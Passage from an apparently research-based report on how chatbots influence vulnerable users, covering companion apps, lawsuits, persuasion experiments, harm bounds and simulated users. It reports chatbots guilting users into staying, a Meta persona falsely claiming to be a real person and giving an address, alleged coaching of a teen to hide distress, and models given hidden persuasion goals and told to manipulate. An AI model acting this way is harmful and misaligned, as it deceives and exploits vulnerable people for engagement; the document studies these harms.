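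To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated moderately with the model's (*r* = 0.49) and slightly less with one another's (*r* = 0.41). In 80% of their ratings, they considered the simulated user's message broadly plausible or genuine.

Still, the users were simulated and were instructed to stay in character while trying to provoke unsafe replies. The scores therefore show what chatbots can do under such pressure, not how often real patients receive unsafe replies. SIM-VAIL also cannot show whether a reply would worsen anyone's symptoms or earn the chatbot more reward.

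### Insecure attachment

Some people fear rejection and seek closeness intensely, while others avoid intimacy. Psychologists call these tendencies attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance, and *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) applies them to chatbot use. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship. When a user with attachment anxiety says goodnight to one, it may reply that it will be lonely. The user feels guilty or fears losing the relationship, and stays to comfort the chatbot. The longer session benefits a company that makes its money from use.

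Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported similar behaviour. One participant's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him. When another participant complained of being tired of studying, their companion turned the conversation to its own needs. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that such appeals work on two motives at once, the wish for comfort and the wish to look after someone who seems distressed. He cites an audit in which five major companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users tried to leave, and these tactics prolonged conversations even in a general sample of adults. He hypothesises that they work better on people who are more attached to the companion, but leaves this to future experiments.

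Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot can create attachment. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and increased their intention to seek AI companionship.

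A system's incentive to seek a relationship with users therefore depends on its reward. It would gain less as the weeks passed if it were rewarded for users' ratings, but might keep gaining if it were rewarded for return visits. These are average effects among adults in general, so they don't show that insecure attachment makes people more susceptible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) hints that individual differences matter. In an exploratory analysis of 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, a stronger tendency to become attached to others correlated with greater loneliness at the end, even after allowing for loneliness at the start.

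### Loneliness

A companion chatbot offers a lonely person attention at any hour. If talking to it relieves the loneliness, the user and the company that runs the chatbot both benefit. The more worrying possibility is that the user spends evenings with the chatbot instead of with people, stays lonely, and keeps coming back for that reason. A system rewarded for use would be rewarded in both cases, so the reward would not distinguish between them.

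Several studies link conversational AI to less loneliness or distress. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The benefit lasted through a week of daily use but did not grow. He also cites a six-week trial in which students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without one and felt more connected to their university. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later.

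Trials that compare chatbots with another activity are less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot daily for three weeks were no less lonely than people who played word games. In their four-week study, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned each of 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but only texting another student reduced loneliness. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports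 a reduction of about 9%. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The researchers caution that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbots might do more for truly isolated people.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly on average, but people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused the average improvement. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

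Year-long surveys suggest that using chatbots for company could increase loneliness and that loneliness could increase chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted more emotional isolation, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. The estimated effects were small, and the second survey measured chatbot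 use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it cannot establish which came first.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 1,131 Character.AI users by members of the same team. At first, more intense use seemed to go with higher well-being. When the researchers took people's circumstances into account, it went with lower well-being among those who had small social networks, especially if they had come to the chatbot mainly for companionship. This doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, because unhappy people with few friends may use chatbots more. But anyone who relied on the overall association would have expected more intense use to go with higher well-being for these users too.

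## Influence on children, older people and people with cognitive impairment

Anyone can become distressed or lonely, and a user's birth date or medical record won't show it. Children, older people and people with cognitive impairment seem easier to include in an analysis because their age or diagnosis can be recorded. Each group differs from the typical adult in ways that could expose its members to influence, but members of the same group also differ greatly from one another. Researchers know least about people with dementia or an intellectual disability.

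### Children and adolescents

Suppose a 12-year-old tells a chatbot that her classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. The chatbot replies that it cares about her and is proud of her. This is the approval she missed at school, so she comes back the next day. According to Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) in *I am here for you*, this might work especially well on young adolescents because they are very sensitive to how their peers judge them and tend to know less about AI, which makes it easier to mistake a chatbot for a friend. A child who lacks the knowledge to judge a chatbot's claim may then believe it because she sees the chatbot as a friend.

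Kim and colleagues tested the effect of friendly wording on 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each taking part with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations about the group project. In one, the chatbot used a relational style, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). They also trusted it a little more (3.95 against 3.64).

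Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful. However, the relational chatbot's average helpfulness score was 0.41 points higher, a wider gap than for trust, although it was not statistically significant. Some adolescents may therefore have liked the relational chatbot because its advice seemed better. They were also reading somebody else's conversation. The experiment supports the claim that a chatbot's wording creates a feeling of closeness, but it did not measure whether closeness makes adolescents return or follow advice, so the link from closeness to reward remains a guess.

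Among participants who stated a preference, 67% of adolescents chose the relational style and 14% the transparent one, while the rest liked both equally. Another 27 adolescents didn't want to talk to either chatbot. Among parents, 53% chose the relational style and 29% the transparent one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the parents were choosing for their child and may have been cautious. The differences among the adolescents are more informative. Those who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one.

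Audits in which testers pose as young users could show how chatbots treat minors in practice. NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* reports that plaintiffs suing Google cite tests by KORA, an AI safety research group, in which a version of Gemini handled teenage mental health crises appropriately only 7% of the time. The figure describes replies to test scenarios, and the plaintiffs picked it to support their case.

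A company's rules can also allow its chatbots to influence vulnerable users. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, called its examples of such conversations erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

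### Lawsuits over harm to minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot*, she alleged that the company programmed its chatbots to pass as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) also reports her allegations that his relationship with the chatbots led him to withdraw from his family and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. If Garcia is right, her son became attached to a machine and also had to judge a false claim of professional expertise.

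No court has decided whether Garcia is right, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward. The companies had argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website, the judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

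The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case in October, so no trial will test the allegations. Most of the other family suits against Character.AI ended in the same settlement. Several US states have since sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and those cases are undecided. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

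In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in court papers, sued Google. AFP's *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral* (2026) gives their account. Emma's school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app on its laptops, but she could still use the AI tools in Google Search. Her parents allege that she had no history of mental illness and fell into a severe crisis within months. According to NDTV, they claim that the chatbot told her she had serious psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress from them. They discovered her plans and intervened in time. Google is reviewing the claims and says its AI search has safeguards against self-harm.

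If this account is accurate, Emma's state changed completely during the crisis, but a model that recorded only that she was 13 would have treated her the same as before.

Lawsuits, like the reports of delusions gathered by a support group, can't show how common such harm is and can't easily show what a chatbot contributed to it.

### Older adults

Normal ageing slows mental processing and weakens working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, but leaves vocabulary largely intact. Someone who finds it tiring to weigh a long argument might accept a chatbot's conclusion to save effort. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether age makes people more likely to change their minds in this way.

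Researchers gave two moral dilemmas to 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 in Japan. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man to his death. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate, read ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite view and judged again.

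| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed their judgment | Older adults who reversed their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

Across both dilemmas combined, the age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Older adults moved significantly further along the six-point scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

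Inexperience could explain some of this. Of the younger adults, 84% had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones. Earlier use did not predict who reversed a judgment, but that is weak evidence against this explanation. Only nine older participants had used a language model and only nine younger ones hadn't, which makes it hard to separate the effect of experience from that of age.

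The arguments in this experiment also offered reasons and avoided emotional appeals, so Tamura and colleagues measured openness to honest persuasion, not manipulation. They did not test the same arguments attributed to a person, so older adults might have found them just as convincing if they had been.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) studies something closer to manipulation. In this experiment, 205 adults rated on a seven-point scale how far they trusted 40 answers from an AI system, 30 of which were wrong and came with explanations written to make them convincing. When participants relied mainly on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers (4.53) almost as much as right ones (4.59). The youngest adults were the worst at telling them apart. Those aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers no less than right ones, whereas people over 65 trusted wrong answers 1.07 points less, the largest drop of any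 age group. Few participants were that old, and all of them came from a university or an online work platform, so they may have been unusually comfortable with computers.

Other studies also find that older people are wary of AI. In *Personality over Precision* (2025), adults over 55 used ChatGPT less often than younger adults, and people in their thirties trusted it most. In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), a small study of AI literacy, one older participant said they would consult a doctor before an AI system, and another called AI "scary".

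Wariness of AI helps only if people know they are dealing with it. Carrier Management (2025) describes a test in which Reuters and a phishing researcher sent scam emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers in the United States. About 11% clicked on one. The test had no younger comparison group, so it can't show that age affected how many people clicked.

Fraud statistics, which mostly concern human swindlers, also suggest that susceptibility varies widely among older people. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* cites estimates that between 5% and 17% of people aged 60 and over suffer financial exploitation each year. The true share is uncertain because many victims never report fraud and researchers measure it in different ways.

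### Cognitive impairment

In a long conversation with a chatbot, users have to remember earlier messages, notice when a new one contradicts them, and keep track of where claims came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. Most users hardly notice these demands. But a user who has forgotten being told that the chatbot is an AI may see no contradiction when it later claims to be a person. The chatbot can then keep making false claims that would lead someone with a better memory to stop trusting it.

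In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, older adults who reversed their judgment in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't. No such pattern appeared in the switch dilemma or among younger adults. None of the participants reported a history of dementia, so the differences were within the normal range.

*Practical judgment in aging* (Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues, 2026), a study that did not involve AI, compared 93 adults aged 60 to 90. Thirty had no impairment, 33 had noticed a decline but scored normally on tests, and 30 had mild cognitive impairment, which falls short of dementia. On a test of everyday judgment with a maximum score of 45, the unimpaired group averaged 37.3 and the mildly impaired group 34.4. The standard deviation within the impaired group was 4.4, larger than the gap between the two averages, so many people with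 a diagnosis would have outscored people without one.

The three groups rated their own susceptibility to scams about equally, and participants with better judgment tended to rate themselves as slightly more susceptible. But relatives and friends considered the people who had noticed a decline more vulnerable to exploitation than the unimpaired group, even though both groups had normal test scores. Surveying users about whether they are easy to mislead could therefore miss some of those who are.

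Sergeyev and colleagues suggest that vulnerability to fraud may rise in the early stages of cognitive decline and fall later. People with mild problems still answer the phone and manage their own money, while people with severe dementia have less contact with strangers. But the study included nobody with dementia, so it could not test whether vulnerability falls. A chatbot on a tablet might reach people whom telephone swindlers no longer reach.

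The best-documented case is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. Horwitz reconstructed it from interviews with his family and a transcript of his chats. Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and, according to his family, never regained his mental focus. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening. In March he set out at night to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later.

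The conversation placed all of these demands on him. It opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The persona introduced itself as an older sister and later professed romantic feelings. Wongbandue mentioned his stroke and his confusion, and he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied that it was and gave him an address and a door code. He had doubts, but the chatbot was the only source he consulted about them. His daughter believes that an honest answer would probably have deterred him.

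The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, and the family's account links those messages to Wongbandue's journey. Neither can show that the stroke affected his response, since he had no diagnosis of dementia and nobody knows how he would have responded ten years earlier. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Four months later, a Reuters reporter tested Billie and other Meta personas. They still flirted, claimed to be real people and often proposed meetings without prompting. The chatbot could therefore mislead Wongbandue without singling him out. The same messages might amuse a user who knows that Billie is fictional and send another to the railway station. Employees told Horwitz that Meta's rules reflected its emphasis on engagement. This is consistent with training that rewarded flirtation because it kept users engaged, but there is no public evidence that Meta trained the persona that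 way.

Research on chatbots for people with dementia has focused on benefits. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study in which a language model regularly phoned older people with dementia to talk. Their memory improved, but their attention and language did not, and the gains were larger for women and varied with education. These measures can't show whether participants believed the caller was human or whether they would have done what it asked.

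The need for consent is one reason for the lack of evidence. Researchers normally need participants who can understand a study and agree to it, and a study of manipulation is hard to explain in advance without spoiling it. Sergeyev and colleagues required written consent and excluded people with learning disabilities, neurodevelopmental disorders or a stroke visible on a brain scan, so Wongbandue would probably not have qualified. These rules protect people from experiments they can't properly agree to, but they also exclude some of the users a chatbot could most easily mislead.

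Evidence on intellectual disability is thinner still. Al-Refai and colleagues discuss learning disabilities, but in university students with conditions such as dyslexia, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The students found AI useful for reading and organizing their work, and some worried about losing skills. Survey answers from students who can describe such worries provide little evidence about people who have trouble with reasoning and everyday decisions.

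### What age leaves out

Age predicts little about how an individual will respond. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with adolescents, younger participants trusted the relational chatbot slightly more, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust (*r* = −0.15). In Tamura and colleagues' switch dilemma, 29 of the 74 older adults and 13 of the 56 younger ones reversed their judgment. A prediction that every older participant and no younger one would reverse would have been correct for 72 of the 130 people, compared with 88 for a prediction that nobody would.

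Grouping users only by age can hide a route of influence, just as averaging over everyone does. Suppose 20% of the users in the chatbot example are over 65 and are four times as likely as younger users to be susceptible, while the overall susceptible share is still 2%.

| Age | Share of users | Susceptible | Approve honest reply | Approve pressuring reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 20% | 5% | 0.785 | 0.615 |
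| 65 or under | 80% | 1.25% | 0.796 | 0.604 |

In both age groups, the susceptible share is far below the one-third above which pressure benefits the chatbot. A chatbot that knew only users' ages would therefore gain nothing from pressure, and the value of information for age alone would be zero. A chatbot that could recognize the susceptible users would still gain 0.008 per reply, as before. Half of those users are 65 or under, so a safeguard for older people would not protect them. Age could still be useful when combined with other information, such as an older user's mention of a stroke.

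Rules based on age do have a practical advantage, because a company can apply them without judging how susceptible each person is. Duffy reports that in late 2025 Character.AI announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This protects susceptible minors but also excludes many who are not susceptible. A rule that covers only minors also does not protect susceptible adults such as Wongbandue. When Meta withdrew its permission for romantic role-play with children in August 2025, it left the permission for adults in place.

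## What experiments and simulated users reveal about individual differences

Experiments on AI persuasion have so far found little evidence that some people are much easier to influence than others. Researchers have compared people by age, sex, loneliness, interest in politics and trust in AI, and usually found little or no difference in how an AI system affected them. These findings are a weak reason to keep modelling one typical human, because they depend heavily on who took part, how many of them were susceptible and what the system tried to persuade them of.

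### Traits that made little difference

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 UK adults to rate on an 11-point scale whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most participants then discussed the question aloud for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o (since retired). The model was instructed to hold one of the two positions in some conversations and had no assigned position in others. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model. Everyone then answered the question again.

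Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model took that side, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it took the other. When the model had no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough". None of these effects differed significantly between men and women (*p* = 0.50) or between age groups (*p* = 0.99).

People's starting opinions did affect how far they moved. By the study's estimates, a model arguing for "not far enough" moved someone who began three points from the midpoint by about 1.7 points if they started on the opposite side, but by only about 0.2 if they started on the model's side.

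Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested more traits on more people. Their 1,523 American participants each considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomized whether participants first discussed it with a language model for three minutes, and whether that model had instructions to argue for one side. Models told to argue for a side shifted people toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than models that simply discussed the topic, which had no detectable effect.

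Before collecting these data, Aldahoul and colleagues named six factors that might change the effect, which kept them from searching the results for patterns afterwards. Trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics and the range of news a person follows made no significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The sixth factor was whether the model argued against the participant's own party. People were influenced less when it did, but this result was significant only when all conversations were analyzed together, and it contradicted both the prediction and an earlier pilot.

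People who disagreed with the model moved further toward its position in the voice experiment, but people whose party it opposed moved less in the political one. This may be partly because the voice experiment used an 11-point scale, which gives someone far from the model's position more room to move toward it, while participants in the political experiment could only support or oppose a proposal. The evidence doesn't support a general rule about which of these people are easier to persuade.

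In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) studied AI use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. This is closer to the harms of companion chatbots. They followed up 114 American adults from a five-week experiment in 2024. Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (*r* = 0.03). Neither impulsiveness nor having a mental health condition predicted it. Older participants reported more problematic use (a standardized coefficient of 0.24), but only 14 of the 114 were over 55, so "older" here mostly means middle-aged.

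Two other findings suggest that loneliness may still matter. People who were lonely at the follow-up reported more problematic use at that time (*r* = 0.29), though the survey can't show which came first. And participants who had said in 2024 that they used AI at all for company, which included using it to relieve loneliness, scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale a year later. A lonely person who turns to a chatbot for relief may therefore be at risk when an equally lonely person who phones a sister is not, even though both would have the same loneliness score.

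### Differences between topics and countries

In the largest of these experiments, results differed clearly between topics and countries, but not between kinds of people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, investment and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants stated a view, such as how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in the other. The other participants read cards that favoured one side.

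The table shows how many of the people who started out on the opposite side ended up agreeing with the side they heard.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

A test of health advice alone would have shown the model with a hidden goal to be no more persuasive than a set of cards. This is partly because the health cards, which took the form of reviews from other users, changed more minds than the cards on the other topics. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health.

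The country comparisons are easier to misread because they don't measure how much the AI added. Akbulut and colleagues combined everyone in a country, including those who had only read cards, and compared how often people changed their views, signed petitions or spent money. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, as did 5 of the 12 between the UK and the US. If people in one country sign petitions more readily, its results will differ even if the AI has the same effect everywhere. The policies and investment funds also differed from country to country.

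Akbulut and colleagues recruited their participants through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. They describe no screening for poor health or distress, but they measured neither. Their questionnaires covered attitudes to AI, financial literacy and interest in one's own health. They name vulnerable populations as a subject for future work. The experiment is good evidence that a result from one setting may not carry over to another, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a bereaved or confused participant would have responded differently.

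### How real differences could go undetected

People who are easy to influence may be missing from a study even when nobody excludes them on purpose. Of the 149 people whom Suh and colleagues could have followed up, 35 did not complete the final survey. Of those 35, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. By these figures, the study lost about a third of the participants with a condition and about one in eight of the others. The dropouts were also more impulsive. By the end, only seven participants scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use.

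Quality checks could have a similar effect. Aldahoul and colleagues removed 15 participants for careless answers and 45 whose responses suggested they had pasted in text from another chatbot. Such checks are sensible in a survey, but they might also exclude people with failing memories, whose answers can look careless.

Even if susceptible people take part, there may be too few to affect the result. If 2% of participants were susceptible, the voice experiment would include 12 such people, spread over four conditions. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues would include about 200, or seven or eight per condition in each study.

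Comparing age groups helps surprisingly little. In the earlier version of the chatbot example, 5% of users over 65 were susceptible, compared with 1.25% of everyone else. At those rates, pressure would lower average approval by 17 percentage points among older users and by 19.25 among younger ones. An experiment comparing honest and pressuring replies would need about 78,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that 2.25-point gap. With 616 participants, the chance would be about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm if age made no difference. An experiment of this size would therefore probably find no statistically significant age difference, even if older people are four times as likely to be susceptible.

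Suh and colleagues call their result on personal characteristics inconclusive for a similar reason. A study of 114 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.26 or stronger. The 95% confidence interval around their estimate for loneliness is roughly −0.15 to 0.21, so a modest link remains possible.

The stakes in these experiments were also low. Akbulut and colleagues explain that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they used invented supplements, imaginary investments and bonuses of a few dollars or less. This makes the experiments poor tests of how distress and loneliness might make people easier to manipulate. The threat of being left to cope alone might work on an isolated person worried about a diagnosis, but there is no obvious reason that person would be easier to persuade about taxes.

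In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, participants were less likely to come round to the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt. The average could look like this whether such appeals put most people off but worked on a few, they worked on nobody, or the model appealed to fear whenever a participant resisted.

The null results still rule out some possibilities. The voice experiment could easily have missed a half-point difference between men and women, but it would almost certainly have detected it if the model had persuaded only one sex. Aldahoul and colleagues' results count against the idea that AI persuades only people who ignore the news or have never used a chatbot. A representative-human model may therefore be adequate for forecasting how political arguments will affect adults in general. A safeguard that covered only people unfamiliar with AI would miss many of the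 people steered models persuaded.

### What an ordinary trial cannot show

A larger sample would give enough statistical power, but a trial would still show only one of each person's two possible outcomes, with the system or without it. If each outcome is either good or bad, such as keeping in touch with friends or losing touch, there are four kinds of people, one for each combination of outcomes.

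| Without the system | With the system | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | *a* |
| Good | Bad (harmed) | *h* |
| Bad | Good (helped) | *b* |
| Bad | Bad | *c* |

A randomized trial can estimate the rate of good outcomes without the system, μ₀, and with it, μ₁. From the table,

$$\mu_0=a+h,\qquad \mu_1=a+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\mu_0-\mu_1+b.$$

Since *b* cannot be negative, the share harmed is at least μ₀ − μ₁, and of course it is at least zero. Everyone who is harmed would have had a good outcome without the system, so *h* is at most μ₀. They all have a bad outcome with it, so *h* is also at most 1 − μ₁. Together,

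$$\max(0,\ \mu_0-\mu_1)\ \le\ h\ \le\ \min(\mu_0,\ 1-\mu_1).$$

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that these bounds are the tightest possible when only the two rates are known. If both rates are 50%, the average effect is zero, and the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%. In the family of Zeus, where both survival rates are 50%, the share harmed is 30%.

The same calculation applies to the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues if keeping one's original view counts as the good outcome. On investment, the model told to manipulate changed the minds of at least 30% of its opponents who would have held out against the cards, and at most 65%. On health, the model with only a hidden goal changed slightly fewer minds than the cards did. Yet it could have won over as many as 41% who would have resisted the cards, while the cards won over a different group. (These ranges ignore sampling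 error.)

Asking participants doesn't supply the missing outcome. In the voice experiment, people rated the model about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although how much it moved them varied greatly with the position.

Recording the right facts about people can narrow the range. The experimenter works out the bounds for each group *x*, which makes up a share *q*(*x*) of the population, and then averages them:

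$$\sum_x q(x)\max\{0,\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x)\}\ \le\ h\ \le\ \sum_x q(x)\min\{\mu_0(x),1-\mu_1(x)\}.$$

Suppose half of the participants are lonely, and the system lowers their rate of good outcomes from 80% to 40% while raising the rate among the others from 20% to 60%. The overall rate is 50% with or without the system, so from the overall rates alone, the share of participants harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The separate rates for each group narrow that range. The system must have harmed between 40% and 60% of the lonely participants and at most 20% of the others, which comes to between 20% and 40% of all participants.

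Data on a trait can help limit how many people a system could have harmed, even if the average effect is the same whatever the trait. Suppose half of the participants have good outcomes 90% of the time, with or without the system, and the other half 10% of the time. Then the system can have harmed at most 10% of participants. If the experimenter didn't know who was in which half, the limit would be 50%. An experimenter who finds that a trait makes no difference to the average effect should therefore still keep the data on it.

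In the chatbot example, the same method gives limits on the share of users who would approve if the chatbot pressured them but not if it was honest. The overall approval rates of 0.794 and 0.606 put this share between 0 and 20.6%. If the experimenter records who is susceptible, the lower limit rises to 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%, and the upper limit doesn't change. A trial that records type can therefore prove that pressure works on some users. The minimum share it establishes equals the 0.008 that the chatbot gains by knowing each user's type, so it also measures the chatbot's incentive to find susceptible users.

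### Simulated users

Simulated users avoid several of these difficulties. Nobody gets hurt, and researchers can create as many distressed users as they like. They can also run the same conversation twice with the same simulated user, once with an honest reply and once with a manipulative one, and compare the outcomes. Researchers still need to know whether a real person would react as the simulated one does.

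Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation in conversations with both real and simulated participants, which allows a rare comparison. The table shows how many of the model's replies about public policy contained a manipulative tactic.

| Instructions to the AI | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

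In the simulation, as with real people, instructions to manipulate increased manipulation, but the rates with and without those instructions were both more than twice as high as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants probably behaved differently in conversation. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers could give the model harsher instructions when no human would read its replies. Still, simulations alone could produce a badly wrong estimate of how often users encounter manipulation.

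The instructions for the simulated participants also set how susceptible they were. Each had high or low expertise and high or low resistance, and those low in both were told to tend to accept the model's advice. If such a user gives in, that shows the language model playing the user followed its instructions, not that people who know little about a subject give in. The same is true of the 2% of simulated users who rewarded manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which shows what a chatbot can learn if such users exist. Evidence that they exist has to come from other work.

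Human judges can check some parts of a simulation. In SIM-VAIL, doctors found most of the simulated patients' messages plausible, but a plausible message doesn't show that the patient's next reaction is accurate. Language models often score the conversations, and those scores need checking too. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to identify manipulative tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

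Researchers can also describe a vulnerable user to the people or models who judge the advice, without simulating the user's reactions. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann et al., 2026) compared ratings of the same financial and health advice from raters who knew the user's circumstances and raters who didn't. For highly vulnerable users, the average safety score was about 5 out of 7 from raters who knew nothing about the person and about 3 from those who did. Adding the details that people said they would normally disclose to a chatbot brought no significant improvement. Safety tests that ignore the user can therefore overrate advice for the people most at risk. But the user profiles were invented, and the raters were predicting the effects of the advice without observing anyone who followed it.

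Researchers can reuse real users' words instead of inventing them. Aldahoul and colleagues took questions from 1,019 political conversations people had with ChatGPT, put them to five newer models, and had three other models judge the political slant of the answers. The judges classed 30% of the answers from one newer model, Mistral Large 3, as liberal, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's original answers. This method can compare how models respond to real questions, but it can't show how people react to the new answers, because the users never saw them.

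A stronger test would simulate an experiment already run on real people and check whether the simulated groups differ in the same way as the real ones. In a simulation of the voice experiment, for example, men and women should move by similar amounts, and people who disagree with a model arguing for "not far enough" should move further than those who agree with it. A simulation that passed could still be wrong about someone with dementia or in a manic episode. Researchers would need results from such people to check those reactions, but experiments on manipulation tend to leave them out.

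## How a system tells users apart, and when that changes what it does

So far, the chatbot in the example has had either full information about each user's type or none. Real systems have partial information. They receive type signals, meaning anything that carries information about a user's type, and most of these signals are unreliable.

### Clues in ordinary use

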